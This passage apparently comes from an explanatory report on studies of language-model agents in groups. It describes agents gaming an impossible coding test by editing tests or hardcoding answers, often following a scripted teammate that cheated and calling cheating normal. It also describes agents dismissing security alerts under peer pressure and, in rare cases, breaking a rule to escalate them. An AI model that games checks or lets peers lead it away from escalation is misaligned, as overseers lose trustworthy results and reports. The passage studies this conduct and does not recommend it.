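### Misconduct by example

An agent can also influence its peers without rewarding or penalising them. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested this with 420 teams of three language-model agents. Each agent had to write a short program that passed five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. In one task, the program had to identify leap years, but a test wrongly counted 1900 as a leap year. An agent could pass all five only by cheating, either by editing the tests or by writing the wrong answer into its program for that one case. The prompt added pressure by saying the agent had already failed three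 times.

A scripted fourth teammate had the same problem. In a third of the teams, it posted that it had cheated and that "everyone does it". In another third, it posted that it had left the test failing and had explained why in its report. In the rest, it said nothing. Ozer and colleagues assigned these conditions at random, so agents could not choose teammates who were like them. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

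| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3 | 45.0 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All models | 62.9 | 55.7 | 66.2 |

Both effects were statistically significant when Ozer and colleagues compared agents with the same model and task, but DeepSeek agents accounted for most of each effect. The models that always or never cheated had little room to change. Timing also mattered, because the teammate posted its message only after every agent had run its tests once. By then, 86% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the wrong answer into their programs, and none of them read the message. DeepSeek agents usually tried an honest solution first, so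 the message could still influence them.

Agents also picked up the cheating teammate's excuse that cheating was normal. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% of those that had read or could have read the teammate's message described cheating as normal, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent teammate. Some called cheating the team's norm, although only one teammate had mentioned it. AI judges and a human coder agreed only moderately on which statements described cheating as normal, but the human coder also found more of them in teams with a cheating teammate.

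Ozer and colleagues told half the teams that a human auditor would review the chat. In these teams, 6.3% of agents discussed their tasks, which the instructions forbade, compared with 3.2% in the other teams. The researchers had expected the auditor to discourage this. Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report it to. Agents that expected an auditor also cheated slightly less, by 3 to 8 percentage points depending on the teammate. This last comparison was exploratory, and the auditor was supposed to read only the chat, not the programs.

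The auditor made little difference to whether agents reported the cheating teammate. In their final reports, 31.0% did so with an auditor and 29.0% without one. The choice of model mattered far more. The two Claude models reported the teammate in 87% to 97% of cases, and the other models in at most 20%. Reporting reduced an agent's reward in Casheekar and Tangirala's game but not here, so these rates might fall if agents lost reward for reporting.

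Most of these agents would have cheated even if they had worked alone. In an earlier study by Ozer and a colleague, DeepSeek cheated in 77.5% of cases when alone, almost the same as with a silent teammate. The comparison is rough because the earlier prompt put slightly more pressure on the agents, but it suggests that DeepSeek would have cheated less alone than with a cheating teammate, and more than with an honest one.

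An honest teammate might therefore limit the damage, but it did not help in a smaller set of 60 teams that mixed models from different companies. In those teams, 65.0% of agents cheated with an honest teammate and 60.0% with a silent one. Clear instructions can influence an agent before it decides whether to cheat. Ozer and colleagues report that in the earlier study, cheating fell when the prompt said that the written specification took priority over the tests.

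### Agents that never change their minds

The scripted teammate posted only once, whereas Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied lasting pressure in populations of agents that repeatedly judged a security alert in pairs. Each agent could escalate the alert to a human or dismiss it, and remembered its last few partners' choices. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that they would earn points for matching their partner's choice. They then replaced some agents with committed ones that always dismissed the alert.

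As the number of committed agents grew, the other agents dismissed borderline alerts more often. Even without committed agents, tests of a single agent did not reliably predict a population's behavior. Two alerts that an isolated agent judged almost alike had quite different dismissal rates in a group, one higher than in isolation and the other lower.

Before adding committed agents to a population, Magistrali and Shani predicted their average effect fairly accurately from how the existing agents responded to one another in normal operation. An operator could use such a forecast to find vulnerable populations in advance.

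Neither escalating nor dismissing the borderline alerts was clearly wrong, so a separate test, which required agents to escalate any alert with a missing audit record, is better evidence about safety. Violations of this rule increased when committed agents argued for dismissal, but remained rare. Letting agents see one another's reasons sometimes weakened the influence of committed agents, but it could also make the population more inclined to dismiss alerts before the committed agents arrived.

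Once the researchers removed or replaced the committed agents, average behaviour moved back towards its original level, even after a long period of pressure. Some populations temporarily relapsed. All these populations used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a prompt that told it to value agreement, so other agents may respond differently.

Recovery would be harder in the group of robots that punish anyone who refuses to cut corners. Every member of that group enforces the rule, so replacing the few robots that introduced it would leave enough enforcers to keep it going.
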